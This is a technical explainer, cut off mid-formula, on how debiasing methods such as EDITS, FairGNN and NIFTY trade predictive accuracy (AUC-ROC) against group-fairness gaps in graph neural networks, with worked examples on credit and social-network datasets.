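# Fairness–accuracy trade-offs in graph neural networks: how much predictive performance debiasing costs GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN

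## Graph neural networks, group fairness and AUC-ROC

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions about the nodes of a graph, using each node's own attributes and those of the nodes linked to it. When the nodes represent people, the predictions can differ systematically between groups, such as men and women or younger and older borrowers. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to shrink those differences without making the predictions much worse.

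A bank that wants to predict which clients are good credit risks can link clients with similar accounts and train a GNN on the resulting graph, so that each client's score depends partly on similar clients. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, built such a graph from the records of 1,000 clients of a German bank. When they trained an ordinary GNN on it, the shares of men and women in the predicted positive class differed by 42 percentage points, averaged over five runs. Deleting the gender column may not close this gap. Merchant and Castillo (2023) point out in *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* that closeness to other members of a group can reveal membership, and that the network can carry this information into its predictions.

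A debiasing method is a change to the data, the training or the predictions that aims to reduce such gaps. The practical question is how much it lowers the predictive performance of three common GNN architectures, GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN. The usual measure of performance is AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC change is the AUC-ROC of the debiased model minus that of the vanilla model, which is the same architecture without debiasing. One point of AUC change is 0.01.

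### Message passing in GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN

Nearly all GNNs work by message passing, a framework that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, distilled from several earlier models of molecules. Each node $v$ starts with a vector of its own attributes, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. In every layer the node collects the current vectors of its neighbours $N(v)$, condenses them into one vector, and merges that with its own:

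$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

After two layers, a client's vector, or representation, holds information about the client's neighbours and their neighbours. A final classifier turns this vector into a score. GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN differ in how they aggregate the neighbours' vectors and combine them with the client's own.

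Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network, or GCN. It treats a node as one of its own neighbours and takes a weighted average over the whole set:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(k)} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u^{(k-1)}}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}\Big)$$

Here $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$ (its degree), $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If all nodes have the same degree, the sum is a plain average. The node's own vector is included in the sum with weight $1/(d_v+1)$ and is not kept separately.

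GraphSAGE has such a channel. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, draw a random sample $S(v)$ of the neighbours, average their vectors, and place the average next to the node's own vector instead of mixing the two:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(k)} \Big[\, h_v^{(k-1)} \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{|S(v)|}\sum_{u \in S(v)} h_u^{(k-1)} \Big]\Big)$$

The double bar means that the two vectors are joined end to end. The algorithm then rescales each result to length one. Different columns of $W^{(k)}$ multiply the two halves, so training can give the neighbours a large weight, a small one or almost none. Hamilton and colleagues used two layers, with samples of 25 and 10 neighbours, and found that keeping a node's own vector separate improved performance considerably. They also tested alternatives to the average, including one that takes the maximum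 of each coordinate over the neighbours.

The graph isomorphism network, or GIN, adds where the other two average. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, designed it to distinguish as many different neighbourhoods as message passing can:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary small neural network that uses no graph, and $\epsilon$ is a number either set by the designer or learned during training. Xu and colleagues proved that a mean retains only the proportions of different kinds of neighbour, while a sum can retain the counts. Suppose one client has 4 neighbours, 3 of them women, and another has 40 neighbours, 30 of them women. If the neighbours differ in nothing else, their average is the same for both clients, but the second client's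 sum is ten times as large. The overview *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the theoretical gain does not always improve benchmark results.

### How group information spreads along edges

In many social graphs, people mostly link to people like themselves. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, argued that message passing then makes the representations of people in the same group more alike, and those of different groups easier to tell apart. They tested this on two samples of Pokec, a Slovak social network, where the task is to predict a user's working field and the groups are two regions. On Pokec-z, an MLP using only users' own attributes reached an AUC-ROC of 0.713, and its share of positive predictions differed by 3.8 percentage points between the regions. A GCN, which also used the links between users,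 reached 0.772, with a difference of 9.9 points.

Averaging over neighbours can make group membership much easier to infer. Suppose income differs between two groups by half a standard deviation, which makes it a weak clue to group membership. If each person's income is replaced with the average over 18 neighbours, 95% of whom belong to the person's own group, the difference between the groups falls only from 0.50 to 0.45 of the original standard deviation. The spread within each group shrinks much more, from 1 to about 0.24, provided that the neighbours' incomes vary independently. The groups are then about 1.9 of the new standard deviations apart, which makes the averaged income a strong clue. Real neighbours resemble one another in other ways too, so the true effect is smaller. If half of everyone's neighbours came from each group, the same averaging would erase the difference.

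Judging by their update rules, the three architectures could differ here. In a GCN, a person with 95 neighbours, about the average in one widely used credit dataset, contributes roughly 1% of the weight in their own first-layer average, so whatever the neighbourhood reveals about the group dominates. GraphSAGE can learn to rely on the person's own attributes instead, which limits the neighbourhood's influence but preserves any clue to the group in those attributes. Its random sampling also adds some noise. GIN also passes on the number of neighbours. If members of one group have more links than members of the other, the size of the sum becomes a clue to group membership, even when both groups' neighbours have the same mix of attributes. These inferences from the formulas do not settle which architecture ends up with the widest gaps, since that depends on how much the network learns to use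 each signal in training.

### Two fairness gaps and AUC-ROC for ten applicants

Most studies in this field report two gaps. Write $s$ for the sensitive attribute (the attribute that defines the groups, coded 0 or 1), $y$ for a person's true label and $\hat{y}$ for the predicted one. The statistical parity gap compares how often the two groups receive a positive prediction:

$$\Delta_{SP} = \big|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1)\big|$$

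The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison, but only among people whose true label is positive. Write $T_g$ for the share of those people in group $g$ who receive a positive prediction:

$$\Delta_{EO} = |T_0 - T_1|, \qquad T_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g,\ y=1)$$

In lending, statistical parity difference compares approval rates between groups among all applicants, while equal opportunity difference compares them only among applicants who would repay. Zero means the rates are equal. Both measures are absolute differences, so neither shows which group is worse off.

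This example illustrates the definitions with ten invented loan applicants, five from group A and five from group B. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5.

| Applicant | Score | Would repay | Approved at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| A2 | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| B1 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| A3 | 0.65 | no | yes |
| A4 | 0.55 | yes | yes |
| B2 | 0.45 | yes | no |
| B3 | 0.40 | no | no |
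| A5 | 0.35 | no | no |
| B4 | 0.25 | no | no |
| B5 | 0.15 | no | no |

The lender approves four of the five applicants in group A and one of the five in group B, so ΔSP = |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.6. Three people in group A would repay, and all three get a loan. Two people in group B would repay, but only B1 gets a loan, so ΔEO = |1 − 0.5| = 0.5.

For AUC-ROC, pair each of the five people who would repay with each of the five who would not. That makes 25 pairs. The person who would repay has the higher score in 23 of them; the exceptions are the pairs of A3 with A4 and of A3 with B2. AUC-ROC is therefore 23/25 = 0.92. The cut-off of 0.5 played no part in this calculation, because AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores. The gaps depend on the cut-off:

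| Cut-off | People approved | ΔSP | ΔEO | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.92 |

This matters for reading any claim that a method improves fairness without reducing predictive performance. Suppose a debiasing method only lowered every score by 0.2. With the cut-off still at 0.5, ΔSP would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 and AUC-ROC would not change, although the method had just made the lender stricter with everyone. A model that approves everyone, or no one, has gaps of zero. Studies normally keep the cut-off fixed. Merchant and Castillo, for instance, cut the network's raw output at 0, equivalent to a predicted probability of one half.

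AUC-ROC changes only when people overtake one another in the ranking, and whether it rises or falls depends on who overtakes whom. If the lender raises the score of B3, who would not repay, to 0.99, ΔSP falls to 0.4 and ΔEO stays at 0.5. AUC-ROC drops by 0.20 to 0.72 because B3 now outranks all five people who would repay. Raising B2's score to 0.99 instead reduces ΔSP by the same amount, but it brings ΔEO to zero and raises AUC-ROC by 0.04 to 0.96.

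A single AUC-ROC for the whole population is also a poor measure of how each group fares. In the original ranking, the scores order group B perfectly and misorder one of group A's six pairs. Group B still fares worse because its scores are lower overall.

### The standard datasets

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from a handful of graphs. German, Credit and Bail are semi-synthetic. Agarwal and colleagues built them from tables of real people, adding an edge wherever two records were similar enough. Merchant and Castillo reconstructed two of these graphs, linking people whose attribute similarity exceeded 0.8 for German and 0.7 for Credit. Pokec-z, Pokec-n and Penn94 come from social networks, and their edges are friendships.

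The last two columns of the table give homophily, the share of edges that join two people with the same label or the same sensitive attribute. The sizes of the first five graphs come from *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Merchant and Castillo report the size of Penn94 and the homophily of every graph except Bail and Pokec-n.

| Dataset | People | Edges | Sensitive attribute | Label | Origin of edges | Label homophily | Sensitive homophily |
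|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 21,742 | Gender | Good or bad credit risk | Similar credit accounts | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 1,421,858 | Age | Default on card payment | Similar spending and payment | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Bail | 18,876 | 311,870 | Race | Bail or no bail | Similar criminal record and demographics | 0.81 (uncertain) | 0.52 (uncertain) |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 617,958 | Region | Working field | Friendship | 0.74 | 0.95 |
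| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 517,047 | Region | Working field | Friendship | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Penn94 | about 41,000 | about 1.36 million | Gender | Graduation year | Facebook friendship | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The homophily figure for Pokec-n comes from *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022). The figures for Bail are less trustworthy. They come from *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which lists Bail with 19,717 nodes and Credit with 3,327. Those are the sizes of two citation networks that Kipf and Welling used, so the table probably contains a copying error, which may also affect other columns.

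A homophily value means little without the sizes of the groups. In Pokec-z, one region has 1.84 times as many users as the other. If users formed friendships at random, about 54% of edges would join people from the same region, so the observed homophily of 0.95 reflects strong segregation. If Penn94 has about as many men as women, its gender homophily of nearly 0.5 suggests little segregation, and the average of a student's friends carries hardly any information about the student's own gender. In *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to single neighbourhoods. They describe a neighbourhood as leaking no information about a person's group when the neighbours divide evenly between the groups.

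High homophily does not make the edges useful for prediction. Qian and colleagues argue that edges built from similar attributes may add little information beyond the attributes themselves.

Two studies that both name Pokec may not have used the same data. Dai and Wang, who created Pokec-z and Pokec-n, report 882,765 edges and 59 attributes for Pokec-z. Qian and colleagues report 617,958 edges and 69 attributes for a graph with exactly the same number of users. One likely reason for the difference in edges is that friendship on Pokec has a direction, so a mutual friendship can count once or twice. Other versions depart further from the original:

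- *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) describes the original samples as retaining only 1% of labels and sensitive attributes. It replaces them with Pokec-Fair, which has 69,949 users, about 130,000 edges, five job classes and gender as the sensitive attribute.
- *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) uses smaller samples of Pokec-z and Pokec-n to save time. It also rebuilds German by linking each client to the ten most similar others, in place of a similarity threshold.

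The survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) warns that the statistics of these datasets may vary from paper to paper. The results vary too. For a vanilla GCN on Pokec-z, Dai and Wang found a ΔSP of 9.9 percentage points, Qian and colleagues 4.8, and Merchant and Castillo 0.5. The version of the graph is one possible cause, and the size of the training set is another. Dai and Wang trained on 500 labelled users, while Merchant and Castillo trained on 60% of the dataset. Given these differences, it makes no sense to subtract one paper's vanilla result from another paper's debiased result. The datasets are still in use, and *Grad2Fair* (July 2026) tests its method on Bail, Credit, Pokec-z and Pokec-n.

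### Trade-off curves and the Pareto frontier

Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls how hard they push. The method of Agarwal and colleagues, NIFTY, trains a network to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{c} + \lambda\, L_{s}$$

where $L_c$ measures errors in classification and $L_s$ grows when a person's representation changes after a small alteration of the data, such as flipping the sensitive attribute. At λ = 0 only classification counts. As λ rises, the network attends more to $L_s$ and less to predicting the label. Training one model for each of several values of λ, and plotting the gap of each against its AUC-ROC, gives a trade-off curve.

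The curve need not be straight. With GIN on the German graph, Agarwal and colleagues found that values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5 made predictions far less sensitive to flipping the sensitive attribute, with almost no loss in performance, while larger values reduced AUC-ROC. Testing a single value of λ therefore gives only one point on the curve, and the loss in performance may be very different a little further along.

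Researchers compare methods by putting all their models on one plot. Merchant and Castillo place AUC-ROC on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, so the best position is at the bottom right. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model in the comparison dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal models form the Pareto frontier.

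Consider four invented models of the same architecture, tested on the same people:

| Model | AUC-ROC | ΔSP (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.74 | 12 |
| P | 0.73 | 5 |
| Q | 0.72 | 6 |
| R | 0.70 | 2 |

P dominates Q because it ranks people better and has a smaller gap. The vanilla model, P and R are all Pareto-optimal. Moving from the vanilla model to P lowers AUC by one point and narrows the gap by seven percentage points. Moving from P to R lowers AUC by another three points but narrows the gap by only three more percentage points. Whether that second step is worthwhile depends on how much a lender, a regulator or a rejected applicant cares about AUC and the gap.

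The frontier also depends on which measures are compared. If Q had the smallest ΔEO of the four models, no other model would dominate it once ΔEO was included, but a reader who saw only the ΔSP plot would have discarded it. Adding a new method can also remove an old one from the frontier, even if the old one's results haven't changed.

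## How the debiasing methods work

Chen and colleagues group debiasing methods by whether they act before, during or after training, and add a class for hybrids. Some methods are hard to classify. For example, Chen and colleagues list FairGNN under post-processing, although it trains its debiasing component together with the classifier, and Merchant and Castillo place it in the training stage.

The stage at which a method is applied affects how much predictive signal it can lose. Most methods that change the data before training don't use the labels, so they can remove information the classifier needs. Methods applied during training can balance label errors against a fairness penalty at every step. Methods applied after training can use only the scores and the group memberships.

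| Method | Stage | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Before training | Deletes the column with the sensitive attribute |
| EDITS | Before training | Reweights attributes, adds and removes edges |
| PFR-AX | Before training | Replaces the attributes, rebuilds the edges |
| FairDrop | Before each epoch | Removes random edges, mostly within groups |
| Undersampling | Before training | Removes training examples |
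| FairGNN | During training | Adds an adversary and a covariance penalty |
| NIFTY | During training | Adds an agreement loss, normalises weights |
| FairVGNN | During training | Masks attributes, caps weights |
| FairSIN | Before or during training | Adds estimated attributes of neighbours from the other group |
| PostProcess | After training | Turns some negative predictions into positive ones |

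### Deleting the sensitive attribute

The simplest method, which Merchant and Castillo call Unaware, deletes the sensitive column from the attribute table and trains the GNN as usual. The edges and all other attributes stay the same.

Deleting the column removes only the information that the rest of the data doesn't contain. If a cardholder's age helps to predict default, but spending habits and neighbours already indicate age fairly well, deleting age lowers accuracy only slightly. For the same reason, it may do little to narrow the gap between groups.

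### EDITS: bringing the groups' distributions together

*EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) aims to debias the graph once so that any GNN can then be trained on it. The method takes the node attributes, the edges and each node's group as input, and returns new attributes and edges.

It measures bias with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one group's values would have to move to match the other's. For two groups of equal size and a single attribute, one can sort the values in each group, pair them in order and average the absolute differences. If three men have the values 2, 4 and 6 and three women have 3, 4 and 5, the distance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Both groups average 4, so comparing averages would have missed the difference.

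Attribute bias is the mean of this distance over all $M$ attributes:

$$b_{attr} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} W\big(X_m^{0},\, X_m^{1}\big)$$

where $X_m^0$ and $X_m^1$ are the values of attribute $m$ in the two groups. Equal distributions at the start do not guarantee equal distributions after message passing, as Dong and colleagues demonstrated with an artificial network of 500 men and 500 women. They drew everyone's attributes from the same distribution, then placed the men with the highest values in one tightly linked community and the women with the lowest values in another. Once the values had spread along the edges, the two groups' distributions differed.

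EDITS therefore also measures the distance after propagation. With $A_{norm}$ for the normalised table of edges and $I$ for the identity matrix, it computes

$$P = \alpha A_{norm} + (1-\alpha) I, \qquad R = \big(\beta_1 P + \beta_2 P^2 + \dots + \beta_H P^H\big)X$$

Multiplying by $P^h$ spreads values across up to $h$ edges, and the weights $\beta_h$ decrease with $h$, so close neighbours have more influence than distant ones. Structural bias, $b_{stru}$, is the same average Wasserstein distance, taken over the columns of $R$.

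To reduce both biases together, EDITS represents each attribute of each person as a short list of numbers: the value itself, the value after one step of propagation, and so on up to $H$ steps. It then minimises the distance between the two groups' distributions of these lists. Calculating this distance exactly is intractable, so EDITS approximates it with a small neural network for each attribute. The network gives each list a score and is trained to maximise the difference between the groups' average scores, subject to a limit on its weights. The loss $L_1$ is the sum of these differences over all attributes.

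Training alternates between improving this estimate and changing the data to reduce it. The attribute step learns one weight between 0 and 1 for each attribute and places the weights on the diagonal of a matrix $\Theta$:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; L_1 + \mu_1 \|X\Theta - X\|_F^2 + \mu_2\|\Theta\|_1$$

The $\mu_1$ term keeps the new table close to the old one, and the $\mu_2$ term pushes weights towards zero. At the end EDITS sets a fixed number of the smallest weights to exactly zero. The edge step has the same form:

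$$\min_{\tilde A}\; L_1 + \mu_3 \|\tilde A - A\|_F^2 + \mu_4\|\tilde A\|_1$$

This produces fractional edges, which EDITS turns back into ordinary ones using a threshold $r$. It adds an edge where the entry has risen by more than $r$ times the largest rise in the table, and deletes an edge where the entry has fallen by more than $r$ times the largest fall.

None of these formulas includes the label. If account balances differ between men and women and also predict repayment, EDITS can detect the difference but can't account for the predictive value. The penalties $\mu_1$ and $\mu_3$ keep the data close to its original state, but they limit changes to useful and useless attributes equally. Dong and colleagues also chose the method's settings using only the two bias measures.

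The reweighting may remove less group information than the fall in $b_{attr}$ suggests. Halving an attribute for everyone halves the distance between the groups, but it also halves the differences within each group. A GNN can undo the change by learning a weight twice as large. An attribute is certain to be removed only when its debiasing weight reaches zero, so the lasting changes come from the deleted attributes and the altered edges.

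The edge table also takes a lot of memory. It has one entry for every pair of people, linked or not, so for Pokec-z it has about 4.6 billion entries, or 18 gigabytes in single precision.

### PFR-AX: placing similarly ranked people close together

PFR-AX replaces the data more thoroughly. It is Merchant and Castillo's adaptation for graphs of PFR, which *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) introduced for tabular data. PFR uses side information about which pairs of people are equally deserving to compute new attributes that place the two people in each pair close together. In the name PFR-AX, A stands for the adjacency matrix, which records the edges, and X stands for the attributes.

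The method starts with two auxiliary graphs. The first, $W^X$, links each person to the $k$ people with the most similar nonsensitive attributes. Each edge has weight $\exp(-\|x_u-x_v\|^2/t)$, so more similar pairs get larger weights. For the second, $W^F$, the method ranks each group separately by one chosen variable, divides each ranking into quantiles, and links people who are in the same quantile of different groups. With loan amount as the variable and ten quantiles, every woman in the top tenth of women is linked to every man in the top tenth of men, even if the women's loans are much smaller.

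PFR then finds new vectors $\tilde x_u$ that solve

$$\min_{\tilde X}\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{u,v}\|\tilde x_u-\tilde x_v\|^2\, W^X_{uv} \;+\; \alpha\sum_{u,v}\|\tilde x_u-\tilde x_v\|^2\, W^F_{uv} \qquad \text{subject to } \tilde X^\top \tilde X = I$$

The first sum grows when people with similar attributes end up far apart, and the second grows when equally ranked people from different groups end up far apart. The setting $\alpha$ shifts the balance from preserving the original data to mixing the groups. Without the constraint, the best solution would give everyone the same vector, which makes both sums zero but destroys all information. The constraint forces the new attributes to vary and to differ from one another.

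For the edges, Merchant and Castillo first turn the graph into a table. They use DeepWalk, which gives two nodes similar vectors if short random walks along the edges tend to visit them together. PFR transforms these vectors in the same way as the attributes. An algorithm called EmbeddingReverser then builds a new graph from the result:

1. Start with all the people and no edges.
2. For each person $u$, who had $\delta_u$ edges in the old graph, find the $\delta_u$ people with the closest transformed vectors.
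3. Join $u$ to one of these people, $v$, only if $u$ is also among the $\delta_v$ people closest to $v$.
4. Stop adding edges to anyone who has reached their old number.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until the new graph has as many edges as the old one.

Suppose Ana had three edges in the old graph, and her three closest people are now Ben, Carl and Dora. Ben had five edges and Ana is among his five closest people, so Ana and Ben get an edge in the new graph. Carl had one edge and his closest person is Dora, so Ana and Carl don't get one. Because each person must be among the other's closest, the new graph may have fewer edges than the old one.

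A GNN of any architecture then trains on the new attributes and edges. The PFR-X variant transforms only the attributes, and PFR-A transforms only the edges.

PFR can lose predictive signal at several points. Each new attribute combines many old ones, which may erase small differences between neighbours. Links that exist only in the transformed space can replace friendships that helped predict the label. The loss also depends heavily on the ranking variable, which replaces the judgement about who is equally deserving. If this variable tracks the label closely within each group, $W^F$ joins people who mostly share a label, and mixing them does little harm. Otherwise, PFR draws together people with different labels. Merchant and Castillo ranked clients in German by loan amount and cardholders in Credit by their highest bill in six months. For Pokec-z they used spoken language, which has no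 natural order.

### FairDrop and undersampling

*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) removes edges within groups more often than edges between groups. It was designed for link prediction, which means predicting which pairs of nodes are connected, but a node classifier can also train on the reduced graph. At every training epoch, FairDrop draws a new random subset of the edges. It keeps each edge between groups with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ and each edge within a group with probability $\tfrac12-\delta$, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and ½. The draw does not use the labels or attributes.

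In a graph like Pokec-z, about 95 of every 100 edges join people from the same region. The expected numbers that survive are:

| δ | Edges within groups | Edges between groups | Total | Share within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 23.75 | 3.75 | 27.5 | 86% |
| 0.45 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

To balance the two kinds of edge, FairDrop would have to discard about nine edges out of ten in each epoch. Unless $\delta$ is ½, any dropped edge can return in the next epoch, so the network still trains on most edges at some point. But each update uses far fewer neighbours, and many people will have none left. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives ordinary random edge dropping, which practitioners also use to reduce overfitting.

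Undersampling removes people from the training set. Suppose 300 men in the set repaid and 100 did not, while 100 women repaid and 100 did not. Dropping 200 of the men who repaid gives both groups a base rate of one half, so gender by itself no longer helps to predict the label, but it also discards a third of the 600 training labels. In a graph, the 200 men can lose only their labels and still pass messages to their neighbours, or they can be removed entirely, in which case their neighbours lose that information as well.

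### FairGNN: an adversary that predicts the group

FairGNN, Dai and Wang's method, leaves the data unchanged and trains three networks. The classifier is an ordinary GNN that computes a final representation $h$ for each person. The adversary receives only $h$ and predicts the person's group. The estimator fills in the group for people who have not disclosed it. In the Pokec experiments, the group was the user's region, which was known for only 200 users.

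The estimator is a GCN trained on the people whose group is known, by minimising the cross-entropy error $L_E$. It then predicts the group of everyone else. High homophily, a source of bias in the classifier, helps the estimator because it makes a person's region easier to predict from their friends. Let $\hat s$ be the known group where there is one and the estimated group otherwise.

The classifier and the adversary then train against each other:

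$$\min_{\theta_G}\max_{\theta_A}\; L_A = \mathbb{E}_{h \mid \hat s=1}\big[\log f_A(h)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{h\mid \hat s=0}\big[\log\big(1-f_A(h)\big)\big]$$

Here $f_A(h)$ is the probability the adversary assigns to the person belonging to group 1, and $\theta_G$ and $\theta_A$ are the parameters of the classifier and the adversary. An adversary that always gave the correct group a probability of 0.8 would reach $L_A = 2\log 0.8 \approx -0.45$. If $h$ contained no information about the group, the adversary could do no better than assign 0.5 to everyone, and $L_A$ would fall to $2\log 0.5 \approx -1.39$. Updates to the adversary raise $L_A$, and updates to the classifier lower it by changing the representations.

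Dai and Wang prove what happens if this contest reaches its optimum. For any given representations, the best adversary answers

$$f_A^*(h) = \frac{p(h\mid \hat s=1)}{p(h\mid \hat s=1)+p(h\mid \hat s=0)}$$

Inserting this into $L_A$ gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions of $h$. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical, so at the minimum of $L_A$ the two estimated groups have the same distribution of representations.

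The proof still has to get from estimated groups to true ones. Suppose 80% of the people whom the estimator assigns to group 1 really belong there, along with 30% of those whom it assigns to group 0. Write $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the distributions of $h$ in the true groups. If the estimated groups have equal distributions, then

$$0.8\,p_1 + 0.2\,p_0 = 0.3\,p_1 + 0.7\,p_0$$

which is possible only if $p_1 = p_0$. The predictions depend only on $h$, so both true groups receive positive predictions at the same rate and ΔSP is zero. The estimator does not have to be accurate, as long as the two percentages differ.

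The argument also needs a stronger assumption, that among people of the same true group, the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to $h$. This will rarely hold exactly. Dai and Wang defend it because the estimator and the classifier share no parameters, but both networks use the same attributes and edges. Someone from region 1 whose friends mostly live in region 0 is therefore likely to get both a wrong estimate and an unusual representation.

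The proof also requires the best possible adversary, whereas the experiments used a linear one. A linear adversary can do no better than guessing when the two groups have the same average representation. But the spread of the representations can still differ between the groups, and if it does, the share of people above the cut-off can differ too.

Adversarial training is often unstable, so FairGNN adds a penalty on the predictions themselves:

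$$L_R = \big|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat s, \hat y)\big|$$

In this formula, $\hat y$ is the predicted probability before any cut-off is applied. When everyone's group is known, $L_R$ equals the difference between the groups' average scores multiplied by both groups' shares of the population. For the ten loan applicants in the earlier example, the average scores are 0.67 in group A and 0.40 in group B, so $L_R = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.27 \approx 0.07$. ΔSP was 0.6 at the cut-off of 0.5. Either quantity can change without a matching change in the other, because $L_R$ depends on average scores and ΔSP depends on which applicants clear the cut-off.

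With $L_C$ for the cross-entropy error on the labels, the complete objective is

$$\min_{\theta_G,\theta_E}\max_{\theta_A}\; L_C + L_E + \alpha L_R + \beta L_A$$

Dai and Wang put a minus sign in front of $\beta L_A$. This is correct if $L_A$ is the adversary's cross-entropy error, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes it, but incorrect with $L_A$ as defined above.

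After training, only the classifier is needed. Training removes some predictive signal where the label and the group are correlated. If some occupations are more common in one region, information that helps predict those occupations also helps the adversary predict the region, so training pushes it out of $h$ to an extent set by $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The adversarial objective is also stricter than ΔSP requires, because equal distributions of $h$ across groups would equalise the rates of positive predictions at every cut-off, while the study measures the gap at only one.

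### NIFTY: the same representation after flipping the attribute

NIFTY addresses bias at the level of individuals. Its total loss is $(1-\lambda)L_c + \lambda L_s$, where the agreement term $L_s$ compares each person's representation in the original graph with their representation in an altered copy.

NIFTY makes a new copy of the graph in every epoch. It flips the sensitive attribute from 0 to 1 or the reverse. It adds random noise to each of the other attributes with probability $p_n$, and it drops each edge with probability $p_e$. The same GNN encodes both versions, which gives every person $u$ an original representation $z_u$ and an altered one $\tilde z_u$. The disagreement is

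$$L_s = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\tfrac12\Big(D\big(t(z_u),\,\mathrm{sg}(\tilde z_u)\big) + D\big(t(\tilde z_u),\,\mathrm{sg}(z_u)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The function $t$ is one extra neural layer that maps one representation onto the other. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient": training treats the vector in brackets as fixed and adjusts only the other one. In paired networks of this kind, this helps prevent the useless solution of giving every node the same vector.

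NIFTY also changes the layers of the GNN. Agarwal and colleagues write a layer with one weight matrix for the person's own vector and another for the neighbours:

$$h_u^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(\tilde W_a^{(k)} h_u^{(k-1)} + W_n^{(k)}\sum_{v\in N(u)} h_v^{(k-1)}\Big), \qquad \tilde W_a^{(k)} = \frac{W_a^{(k)}}{\|W_a^{(k)}\|_2}$$

The method divides each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, so that this factor becomes 1. Flipping the sensitive attribute can then provably move a person's final representation by at most the product of these factors over all layers, which is also 1.

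The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because flipping a person's attribute can still change the prediction when the bound is 1. The proof also assumes that the flip leaves the neighbours' vectors unchanged, but from the second layer on, those vectors carry information about the person's own attribute. Finally, only GraphSAGE has two separate matrices of this kind, unlike GCN and GIN.

A more basic limit is that the flip changes only the sensitive attribute, so a woman becomes a man with the same job, income and friends. Spinelli and colleagues point out that full counterfactual data would need a complete causal model, which is rarely available. Because only that attribute changes, a GNN can pass the flip test perfectly by giving the sensitive column a weight of zero, even though its predictions could still depend on income, and through income on gender. Unaware already meets this part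 of NIFTY's objective. Agarwal and colleagues themselves describe any narrowing of ΔSP and ΔEO as an indirect effect, since the loss contains neither gap.

The noise and the missing edges probably matter more for predictive performance. Because they are part of the same altered copy, $L_s$ penalises the network for reacting to small changes in any attribute or edge, including those that help to predict the label, so the network becomes less sensitive overall. At λ = 0.6, the value used in the main experiments, the agreement term has a larger weight than the classification loss.

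### FairVGNN and FairSIN

*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduces FairVGNN, a method that learns which attributes to remove while the GNN is training. Deleting every attribute that correlates with the group before training can miss some, because message passing changes the correlations. In the German graph, for example, an attribute almost unrelated to gender in the original table correlated strongly with it after values had spread along the edges.

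It draws masks at random. Each mask $m$ contains a 1 for every attribute it keeps and a 0 for every attribute it removes, and the probability of keeping each one is learnable. The GNN encodes the masked data, and a discriminator, which has the same role as FairGNN's adversary, predicts each person's group from the representation. The mask generator then minimises

$$L_g = \mathbb{E}_v\big[(d(h_v)-0.5)^2\big] + \alpha\,\|m-\mathbf 1\|^2$$

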